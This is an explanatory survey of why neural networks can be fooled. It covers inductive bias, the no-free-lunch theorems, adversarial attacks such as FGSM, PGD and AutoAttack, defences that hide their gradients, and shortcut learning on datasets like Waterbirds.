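# Why neural networks without built-in prior knowledge can be fooled, and what that implies for their reliability

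## What a network knows before training, and what it means to fool it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, arranged in layers, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "truck". Engineers supply many examples with correct answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters until the outputs mostly match them, so nobody writes down the rule that links input to output. Neural networks now recognise objects, speech and text in everyday products, but they also make errors that no person would make. Changing the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see can turn a correct answer into an absurd one, and a network with an excellent test score can fail in use because it relied on a coincidence in its training pictures.

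A common explanation for why these networks can be fooled is that they lack prior knowledge, meaning knowledge about the task that does not come from the examples. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) attributes serious limitations of deep learning, including vulnerability to attack, to its inability to use what people already know about a domain. Testing this explanation requires being clear about what "without prior knowledge" could mean and what counts as fooling a network.

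### Training and testing a classifier

A standard teaching example is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. It is usually divided into 50,000 images for training (5,000 per category) and 10,000 for testing, according to lecture slides from UC San Diego. For each image, the network computes a score for every category and chooses the category with the highest score. A loss function compares the scores with the correct label and returns a number, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability.

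Gradient descent lowers the loss. For every parameter, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times over the training images. The method is older than deep learning. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) describes the same two steps, choosing a loss and descending it, for linear and logistic regression. The engineer would like to minimise the average loss over all images the network might ever be given, but uses the average over the training set as a substitute.

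A network is checked on test images, and the share it classifies correctly is its clean accuracy. This check assumes, as slides from Georgia Tech state, that training and test data are independent draws from the same source. A high clean accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well the network will classify images from elsewhere, or images that somebody has tampered with.

### Why no learner starts from nothing

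Only four images can be made from two pixels that are each black or white. Suppose the training set contains three of them, with black-white labeled 1 and both white-black and white-white labeled 0. The rule "answer 1 if the left pixel is black" fits all three, and so does "answer 1 if the left pixel is black and the right pixel is white". The two rules disagree on the fourth image, black-black, and the training data doesn't determine which is right.

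A learning procedure's inductive bias is whatever makes it arrive at one of these rules rather than the other. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980, in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, that a learner without any such bias could recall its examples but never classify a new case. Built-in prior knowledge is one kind of inductive bias, the kind a designer puts in on purpose because they know something about the task. Much inductive bias doesn't come from anyone's knowledge. Gradient descent, for example, favours some solutions over others whether or not anyone intended it.

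In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) stated this point mathematically in what is now called a "no free lunch" theorem. Loosely, for any two learning algorithms, the first makes fewer errors outside the training set on as many possible target rules as the second does. In the two-pixel case, two labellings of the four images agree with the training data, and any guess about black-black is right under one and wrong under the other. The same reasoning applies with more pixels, so every learner averages 50% on unseen inputs over all possible two-class problems. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) pointed out that, over all problems, choosing the method that did worst on held-out data succeeds as often as choosing the one that did best.

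The theorem gives equal weight to every possible labelling, and almost all of them are noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, replied that real data have a great deal of structure, which they measured by how far a computer can compress the data. They also found that networks favour compressible patterns well outside the domain they were designed for. They rearranged spreadsheet data, such as records of airline delays, into images and fed these to networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised, although the "images" had no spatial structure. A general preference for simple rules may therefore work for many tasks, without the need to tailor a learner to each one.

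Wolpert does not dispute that real problems are far from uniform, but he objects that this fact alone is not enough to choose an algorithm, because performance depends on how well the algorithm matches the problems it meets. The preference for simplicity is a bet about that match, and seemingly a good one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) add that a purely data-driven algorithm must have its bias built in, whereas many standard algorithms also take a model from the user, and that model supplies the bias.

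None of this explains adversarial failures. The no free lunch theorems concern the existence of problems that a learner handles badly. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish these from doctored or unusual inputs that make a network fail on a problem it otherwise handles well. The theorems establish that some bias is always present, but not that a better bias would stop an attacker.

### From fully connected networks to convolutions

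Built-in prior knowledge is therefore a matter of degree, and the common designs for image recognition have different amounts of it. The fully connected network, or multi-layer perceptron, is near the low end. Every unit in its first layer receives every pixel through a separate weight. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, point out that such a network assumes so little about images that shuffling the pixels of all images in the same way makes no difference to it.

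A convolutional network has much stronger assumptions built in. It slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. Bachmann and colleagues illustrate this with a two-by-three-pixel image and a two-by-two filter. A fully connected layer with two outputs would have twelve free weights, but the convolution sets four to zero and makes the other eight share four values. The zeros encode locality, the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. The sharing encodes the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, so shifting the input shifts the layer's output to match (equivariance). Such a network performs very poorly when the pixels are shuffled, because shuffling breaks both assumptions.

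The vision transformer, from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), lies between these designs. It cuts each image into square patches and passes them to a transformer, a design from language processing in which every patch can exchange information with every other. Each patch has a position marker, but the markers initially contain no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn it. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) removed locality altogether by treating every pixel as a patch.

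| Network | Small patterns combine into larger ones across the image | Same weights at every location | Neighbouring pixels treated as related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | no | no | no |
| Pixel transformer | no | yes | no |
| Vision transformer | no | yes, but less than in a convolutional network | partly, within patches |
| Convolutional | yes | yes | yes |

The benefit of built-in knowledge depends on the amount of training data. Bachmann and colleagues trained networks only on CIFAR-10. Their best fully connected network reached 75.4% accuracy, while a ResNet-18, a convolutional network of modest size, reached 93.2%. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' transformers scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million images. After training on 303 million, their largest transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand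 categories, while a large convolutional network trained on the same collection reached 87.54%. All these accuracies are for unaltered images and don't measure performance under attack.

The table also records only what the designers fixed in advance. A trained network can acquire the same properties from data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) notes that vision transformers can end up more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks, whose exact symmetry breaks down in practice because of aliasing, the distortion from sampling an image too coarsely. Wilson distinguishes hard biases, which rule solutions out, from soft ones, which only favor some solutions over others. His example of a soft bias is a polynomial with many terms, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, fitted to data with a penalty of γʲwⱼ² on the j-th coefficient, where γ is greater than 1. The penalty grows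 steeply with the power of x, so the fit will be a straight line if the data lie on one, but the polynomial can still fit curved data.

### Where knowledge can enter

Designers can build knowledge into a network's architecture, and the convolution is the standard example. They can also build it into the objective, by adding a penalty like Wilson's for unwanted solutions or a penalty for violating a physical equation. Labels can carry knowledge too, if annotators mark a truck's wheels and cab as well as writing "truck". Designers can also add explicit rules. Mumuni and Mumuni describe a logical neural network, due to Riegel and colleagues, in which each neuron represents a logical statement and computes the corresponding logical operation.

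Data augmentation is the easiest to overlook. Engineers routinely add mirrored and cropped copies of the training images under the original labels, which teaches the network that a mirrored cat is still a cat. Bachmann and colleagues first trained a fully connected network on about 12 million other images and then adapted it to CIFAR-10. The network reached 69.9% accuracy without augmentation in the first stage and 91.5% with it. A deeper network, also trained with augmentation, reached 94.2%. They present such results as evidence that scale can compensate for a poor inductive bias. The results do support that claim, but a good part of the compensation came from knowledge that engineers supplied through the data.

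Mumuni and Mumuni also count large pre-trained models as a source of prior knowledge. But these models learn that knowledge from data rather than having it chosen by a designer, so it belongs with the question of what data can replace.

### Two ways to fail

Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who first reported the weakness in deep networks, added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a truck. The picture looked the same to a person, but AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled it an ostrich. An adversarial example is an input like this one, which someone has deliberately changed to make the network give a wrong answer, even though the right answer is still the same.

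The other failure can happen without an attacker. If nearly every cow in a training set stands in a green pasture, a network can score well on that set by responding to the grass, and will then miss a cow on a beach. The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but not in general, and a decision rule that relies on it is a shortcut. Ordinary accuracy can hide the problem. If a test set has 950 cows on grass and 50 on beaches, and the network recognises all the cows on grass but only 10 of those on beaches, its accuracy is 96%. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is 20%.

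To measure worst-group accuracy, someone only has to sort the test images into groups, but measuring resistance to adversarial examples requires searching for inputs that fool the network.

### How attacks work

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition. Let g be a classifier that computes a score gₖ(x) for each category k, and let x be an image that g correctly places in category c. An image z is an adversarial example for x if three conditions hold:

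- the highest score at z belongs to some category other than c
- d(x, z) ≤ ε, where d measures distance and ε is the perturbation budget
- z is a valid image, with every pixel value in the permitted range

The distance is usually L-infinity, the largest change to any single pixel value, or L2, the length of the whole change as a vector. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L-infinity, or eight steps on the 256-step scale of ordinary digital images. The definition omits the right answer at z and assumes that no change within the budget alters that answer. This assumption is itself human knowledge about images.

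Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack may have missed one. A better attack can therefore lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It turns the machinery of training around. The attacker holds the parameters θ fixed, computes how the loss L would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

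z = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here y is the correct label and ∇ₓL is the gradient, which lists how sensitive the loss is to each pixel. A single step is often enough to fool the network. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, another large image classifier, with a budget of 0.007 on their pixel scale, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the idea in smaller steps. The attacker starts at x or at a random point near it, takes a short step that raises the loss, moves any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured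 that an attacker with access only to gradients would not do much better. The conjecture held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained on attacked images. They reported a robust accuracy of about 47%, and Croce and Hein's stronger tests later lowered it to 44%.

The stronger tests are the four attacks in AutoAttack, which counts the network as fooled on an input if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls and restart from the best point so far; they differ in the loss they try to increase. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. Square Attack works by trial and error, using the network's scores but not its gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random component. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, and by more than 10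 percentage points in 13.

### Defences that hide their gradients

Some of those gaps were enormous, mostly because FGSM and PGD follow the gradient. A defence that makes the gradient unusable stops these attacks even when adversarial examples are as plentiful as before. This can happen by accident if a network gives the correct label a probability extremely close to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this problem in a network by Atzmon and colleagues. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its answers, made the attack far more effective.

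The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists other ways a defence can hide its gradient. It can include a step with no usable gradient, add randomness so that the gradient points in a new direction each time, or run the input through so many rounds of computation that the gradient explodes or vanishes. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences without mathematical guarantees from a leading conference that year and found that seven relied on hidden gradients.

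Many of these defences can be recognised because black-box attacks, which can only query the network, succeed where white-box attacks, which have full access to its parameters, fail. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that this pattern is grounds for suspicion. More information should not make an attacker weaker. In Croce and Hein's tests, a defence by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48% robust accuracy against the white-box PGD variant that uses cross-entropy, but only 35.82% against the black-box Square Attack and 0.00% against the full AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4%.

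The absence of these warning signs does not prove that a defence works, however. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned that researchers had begun to treat a list of five such signs as a sufficient test, although defences that add random noise can pass it and still seem strong only because their gradients are hidden. The remaining test is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence. Its designer finds the step that spoils the gradient and works around it, for instance by averaging over many runs of a randomised defence or by replacing a step that has no gradient with a smooth approximation. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. A claim that built-in knowledge makes networks robust is therefore about as reliable as the attack used to test it.

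### The question to test

Attacks worked on AlexNet and GoogLeNet even though both are convolutional networks, with locality and shared weights built in. This complicates the claim that networks can be fooled because they lack prior knowledge. Goodfellow and colleagues instead blame the nearly linear way in which networks respond to inputs with many dimensions. They add that standard training doesn't require networks to resist adversarial examples.

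A defender of the diagnosis can answer that these networks had the wrong knowledge, or too little of it. People know that a faint pattern of noise does not turn a truck into a bird, and AlexNet had no such knowledge built in. The answer has some force, but almost any failure can be redescribed afterwards as a missing piece of knowledge. Testing the diagnosis requires naming the missing piece, building it into a network, keeping the data and the network's size comparable, and trying hard to fool it. If the network becomes more robust even to changes its designer did not have in mind, missing knowledge is a real cause. If it becomes more robust only to the change the designer built in, or less robust to others, then the training objective, the data and the geometry of high-dimensional inputs must explain much of the failure.

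## Why learning from examples alone favours shortcuts

Shortcuts are a good first test of the diagnosis because they arise without an attacker and researchers can control their cause. Researchers can add a spurious correlation to a training set, measure how much a network comes to depend on it, then remove it and train again.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds data set in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They placed birds from one photograph collection on backgrounds from another, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) reports that 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background in training, water for waterbirds and land for landbirds, compared with 50% in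 testing. The test set has 5,794 images (*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation*, 2023).

The rule "answer waterbird if the background is water" is right for 95% of the training images, or about 4,555 of them. It is right for 50% of a test set where half the birds of each class stand on each background, and for none of the waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. As with the cows on grass, a test set with the same mix of backgrounds as the training set would hide the failure.

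Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, in the standard way. On test data with the same mix of groups as the training data, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the group where it did worst. A network that used only the background would have scored about 95% on average and 0% on its worst group, so this one had learned something about birds, but it still misclassified two in five images in its worst group.

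### Many rules fit the same data

The same network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. At least two rules could produce that result, just as two rules fitted the three two-pixel images. The network could classify by the bird itself, or it could classify by the background and memorise the 240 or so exceptions.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. To detect this, they trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. Fifty ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On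 heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The ordinary test scores barely predicted which networks would be more accurate on the pixelated images.

The strength of a shortcut can also depend on the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. Every version agreed about equally well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then had each version compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". In some versions, the association between professions and gender correlated strongly with US employment statistics (0.7), while in others the correlation was much weaker (0.3). All the versions had the same architecture and training data, so those did not determine how strong the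 shortcut would be.

A shortcut can also carry information that the rest of the input lacks. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show. If so, the ink improves accuracy on data from the same source, and more training on such data cannot remove the shortcut, because a network that ignored the ink would score worse. Waterbirds is a less extreme case, because a network that recognised every bird would score 100% on any mixture of backgrounds, but standard training doesn't find that network.

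### The simpler rule comes first

Many rules can fit the same examples. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that simplicity determines which one gradient descent finds. They call a feature simple if a single straight boundary on it is enough to separate the classes, and more complex the more straight pieces the boundary needs.

Shah and colleagues trained four standard convolutional networks on images made of two halves. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half was a photograph of a car or a truck. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to classify the image. All four networks reached 100% accuracy. Swapping in random bottom halves didn't change their accuracy, but swapping in random top halves reduced it to chance. The networks had ignored the vehicles completely, although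 GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

Networks can ignore complex features even when using them would improve accuracy. In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues gave fully connected networks one simple feature that could predict the label 95% of the time, and many complex ones that could each predict it 100% of the time. The networks used only the simple feature and stopped at about 95% test accuracy. Without it, the same networks learned the complex features and reached 100%, which shows that they had enough capacity and data to do so. Two common remedies, averaging several networks and adversarial training (training on attacked inputs), did not make them use the complex features.

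These data sets are artificial, and the definition of simplicity is hard to apply to photographs. Nobody has counted the straight pieces needed to separate photographs of ducks from photographs of sparrows, for example. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier demonstrations relied on partly synthetic images because features are easier to define there, and it gives a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues hypothesise, but do not prove, that real spurious features, such as a background or a texture, are simple in the relevant sense.

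Results on the Waterbirds dataset offer some support for the idea that networks learn shortcuts first. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training early, the network had 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% accuracy in the worst group. These figures are close to the 95% and 0% that a rule based only on the background would achieve, which suggests that the network learned most of what it knew about the birds themselves later in training.

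This is the same preference that Goldblum and colleagues credited with making networks generalise, but on Waterbirds it favours the wrong rule.

### Why the core feature stays weak

A network that first learns to use the background could still learn about birds afterwards, but the shape of the cross-entropy loss hinders this. Let m be the margin, the network's score in favour of the correct answer, which is negative if the network is wrong. With two classes, an image pushes on the network's output with strength 1/(1 + eᵐ). That strength is 0.5 for an image the network is unsure about (m = 0) and 0.007 for one it gets confidently right (m = 5).

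Suppose a network relies on the background alone, with a margin of 5 on the 4,555 matching images and −5 on the 240 exceptions. The matching images then have a combined influence on training of about 30, compared with about 240 for the exceptions. The matching images' share of the total has fallen from 95% at the start of training to about 11%, although they contain nearly all the birds from which the network could have learned. Most of the remaining influence comes from the 240 exceptions, which are few enough for a large network to memorise.

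*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, showed that a slight change in the data can trigger it. They trained a small network to separate two curved, interlocking groups of points, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Then they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the groups. The network now used only one coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard precautions against overfitting did not change this.

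Under certain conditions, strengthening one feature provably lowers the trained network's response to another. The proof covers two interacting features, two classes and networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models. A proposed remedy is to penalise large network outputs, which stops the network from becoming very confident based on a single feature. An engineer can apply this penalty without knowing what the shortcut is.

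### Two mathematical accounts

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that the whole sequence occurs in one simple setting. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The correct label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

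At first, the weights on the shortcut and on the XOR pattern both grow geometrically, but the shortcut has a head start that increases with the square root of d. Later, the weight w on the shortcut changes at each step by approximately

η · w · (1 − λ − ψ(γ))

where η is the step size, γ is the average margin that the shortcut produces, and ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) is the corresponding probability. The weight grows until that probability reaches 1 − λ, which is how often the shortcut is right. Meanwhile the growing margin suppresses the XOR pattern exponentially, for the reason given by gradient starvation. As d increases, accuracy tends to 100% where the shortcut holds and to 0% where it fails, even with enough data to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

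The theorem applies to networks with two layers, trained on fresh examples at every step. It also requires λ, the share of exceptions, to shrink towards zero as d grows. When that share stays fixed, simulations suggest that the shortcut weight overshoots and then falls, and that some neurons begin to learn XOR while others keep the shortcut. In a simplified version with one neuron, the XOR weight grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is 0.28 when 5% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so XOR takes longer to learn when exceptions are rarer. Waterbirds has a fixed 5% share of exceptions, so it is closer to the simulations than to the theorem, and its worst-group accuracy did rise from 6.7% to 60.0% with longer training.

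Lim and colleagues take a different route, through the neural tangent kernel. This is a table that records, for every pair of training images, how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. Mathematicians can break the table down into directions, each a pattern of outputs over the whole training set. One direction might be "high for every image with water, low for the rest". If the table stays fixed during training and the loss is the squared error, the error along direction vᵢ shrinks as

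⟨vᵢ, Y − f(t)⟩ = e^(−ηκᵢt) · ⟨vᵢ, Y⟩

Here Y is the list of correct labels, f(t) is the list of the network's outputs at time t, and κᵢ is the eigenvalue that measures the strength of direction i. If one direction is ten times as strong as another, the error along it will have fallen by 65% by the time the error along the weaker one has fallen by 10%.

Lim and colleagues then show that shortcuts are among the strongest directions. They assume a linear network and data that fall into round clusters, with large clusters for the examples where the shortcut holds and small ones for the exceptions. Directions that point towards large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. These directions also keep more influence after training, provided that the examples within a cluster vary. For example, with four clusters whose centres lie in perpendicular directions at distance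 1 from the origin, each with variance 1, their formula gives a weight of 0.32 to a cluster with 47.5% of the data and 0.02 to one with 2.5%. With no variance, both weights would be 1.

The kernel part of the argument also requires an infinitely wide network. To test whether it holds for a finite one, the researchers measured how well different labels line up with the strongest directions of a ResNet-18. On Waterbirds and a set of celebrity faces, labels based on the shortcut lined up better than the true labels. However, the researchers had chosen those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, which makes the agreement less surprising.

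Both accounts hold that networks rely on shortcuts because these features are frequent and easy to learn, but the kernel results cast doubt on one proposed cure, a penalty on the network's outputs. Pezeshki and colleagues blame cross-entropy for rewarding a large margin on the dominant feature. Lim and colleagues prove that, for linear networks, a very strong output penalty leads to the same boundary as training with the squared error, and that training also favours shortcuts. Changing the loss may weaken a network's reliance on a shortcut, but it doesn't remove the imbalance in the data.

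### Where shortcuts sit in a network

If one layer held the shortcut, engineers could repair that layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for such a layer by training pairs of networks in parallel. One network was trained on clean data and the other on data with a shortcut, and the two shared some layers. By changing which layers were shared, they estimated how much each layer contributed to the extra errors caused by the shortcut. They divided four image networks into six blocks each and used three data sets, including a version of Waterbirds.

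A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet misclassified 2.1% of test birds after further training on images with random backgrounds. When the researchers instead put the matching background on 127 of every 128 training images, the shortcut raised the error to 18.2%. The architecture and the birds were the same in both cases, so the network had all the built-in knowledge it needed to recognise birds as long as the background was uninformative.

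The damage came from more than one block. The blocks before the last one picked up the spurious feature, at a depth that depended on the data. Relatively early blocks picked up watermarks, while the fifth of the six blocks picked up most of the link between gender and hair colour in the celebrity faces. The last layer accounted for 67–88% of the loss of features that would have worked on clean data, which Tsoy and Konstantinov call forgetting. They conclude that repairs to particular layers have to be designed for each data set and architecture.

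### Traces that people cannot see

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied spurious correlations that nobody would notice by looking at the images, unlike the water in Waterbirds. Cameras and image-processing software leave faint traces in the pixels, and different subjects tend to come with different traces. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, football pictures were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. A simple classifier could predict the camera model or the JPEG compression settings from the internal features of trained networks with accuracy well above chance.

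To test whether correlations in the data cause this, the researchers recompressed ImageNet. They defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings, assigned one to each category, and varied how often an image received its category's setting. The stronger the link, the more a ResNet-50's features revealed about the JPEG settings, and the more those settings interfered with recognising objects. Accuracy on the original images fell when the link was strong. The features also revealed more about resizing, camera make and aperture, which the researchers had not manipulated. In a further experiment, they varied the link between subject and camera settings in three sets of 6.4 million captioned images, and interference was again greatest where the link was strongest.

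In a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, the traces were easiest to read in the middle layers and faded towards the output, whereas in one trained with a strong JPEG link they kept getting clearer. A network can therefore register a trace without relying on it, and ordinary networks seem to discard part of what they register.

### Eye scans and sentence patterns

A clinic that uses a medical network may have a different camera from the hospital that supplied the training data. D'Amour and colleagues studied the effect of such a change on a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies on images from the United States and India, varying only the random starting point of the final training stage, and tested them on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more in accuracy on these images than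 on the standard test set of 3,712 images (p = 0.007). Two copies whose predicted probabilities were about equally reliable on the four familiar camera types differed clearly in reliability on the fifth.

The experiment shows that ten networks with similar test results can behave differently in a new clinic, and that the standard test does not reveal this difference beforehand. It does not prove that any of the networks used a camera trace as a shortcut.

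*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines a subtler cue that language models can learn, the grammatical pattern of a sentence. The researchers took facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a city is in, and wrote each type of fact in its own fixed sequence of word classes (adverb, verb, noun and so on). They then further trained OLMo-2, a family of openly available language models, on 21,606 of these examples. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern, but 40% when the same facts were put into a pattern from another subject area. The smaller models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, scored 42% and 51% after the same switch, so greater size did not help.

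The model also gave the usual answer 93% of the time when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, even though this changed the sentence's meaning. The figure fell to 13% with random words in the same grammatical pattern, so the model was not relying on grammar alone.

Shaib and colleagues planted that correlation themselves, but they also looked for natural ones by testing existing models on tasks from a public training collection. When judging the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o scored 69% on familiar patterns and 36% on unfamiliar ones, while OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters scored 85% and 48%. These figures are weaker evidence, because only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on those tasks and the study included no reasoning models. The researchers also counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly in the pattern's original wording, so some drop on the remaining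 patterns would be expected whatever caused the errors.

### Remedies that need to know the shortcut

If the designer knows the shortcut, several methods can weaken it. In group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), Sagawa and colleagues label every training image with its group, such as "waterbird on land", and train the network to minimise the average loss in whichever group is doing worst, instead of the average over all images. Under the usual settings this works only partly, because a network that fits every training image has almost no loss left to reduce in any group. The method is much more effective when a strong penalty on large weights or stopping training early prevents a perfect fit.

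| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Standard, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Last-layer retraining needs fewer labels. An engineer trains a network in the standard way, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on a small set in which all groups are equally common. The central assumption is that the network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that most forgetting happens in the last layer fits this assumption. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) state their conclusion in the title, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.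 Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. LaBonte and Muthukumar add that the assumption lacks a theoretical justification. In the extreme case that their theorem covers, the network barely learns the core feature, which would leave little of it for the last layer to use.

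Instead of group labels, invariant risk minimisation uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals, to find a rule that works in all of them. It can only expose a shortcut whose link to the label differs between environments.

Group DRO comes close to testing whether missing prior knowledge causes networks to learn shortcuts. Its group labels supply the knowledge that the background should not matter, and worst-group accuracy rises by about 25 points with the same images and architecture. Sagawa and colleagues describe the groups as prior knowledge of spurious correlations. But the method protects only groups that someone has defined, and people usually don't know the shortcut in advance. For example, no one would have grouped photographs by JPEG settings before suspecting that those settings were a shortcut.

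Stojnić and colleagues found that the prior knowledge sometimes doesn't need to specify every trace a network should ignore. They added a small layer to existing networks and trained it to hide traces of JPEG settings, and it also hid others, such as those left by the camera. Training a ResNet-50 with random blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey had a similar effect, without any labels for the traces. The network's accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects rose from 26.4% to 30.0%.

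## Why a tiny change to the input can flip the answer

Faint noise made AlexNet mistake a truck for an ostrich, and shortcuts alone do not explain why. Proofs or controlled experiments support three other explanations, all of which can be true of the same network: small changes add up across many pixels, networks rely on features that predict the label but are easily disrupted, and gradient descent tends to produce fragile networks rather than sturdy ones.

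### Many small pushes add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 input values, three per pixel. Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and the attacker may change each value by up to ε = 8/255, about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one, all the small effects point the same way, and the score moves by

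d × 0.001 × ε ≈ 4.7

If coin flips decide which values go up and which go down, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by

√d × 0.001 × ε ≈ 0.012

The aligned change is √d times as effective as the random one, or about 388 times, although both change every value by the same amount. With two classes, a score of 4 in favour of the right answer gives it a probability of 98%. The aligned change would overturn that answer, while the random one would hardly affect it.

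Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to linearity. In a linear model, small changes to many input values add up, so even if no value changes by more than ε, the combined effect can grow in proportion to the number of values. They tested the idea on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% on attacked ones when ε was 0.25, which is large enough to see but leaves the digits readable. At the same ε, a multi-layer network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such networks behave almost linearly because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easy.

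The same arithmetic explains why training with random noise does little to protect a network from an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size per pixel as the attack, and those networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits.

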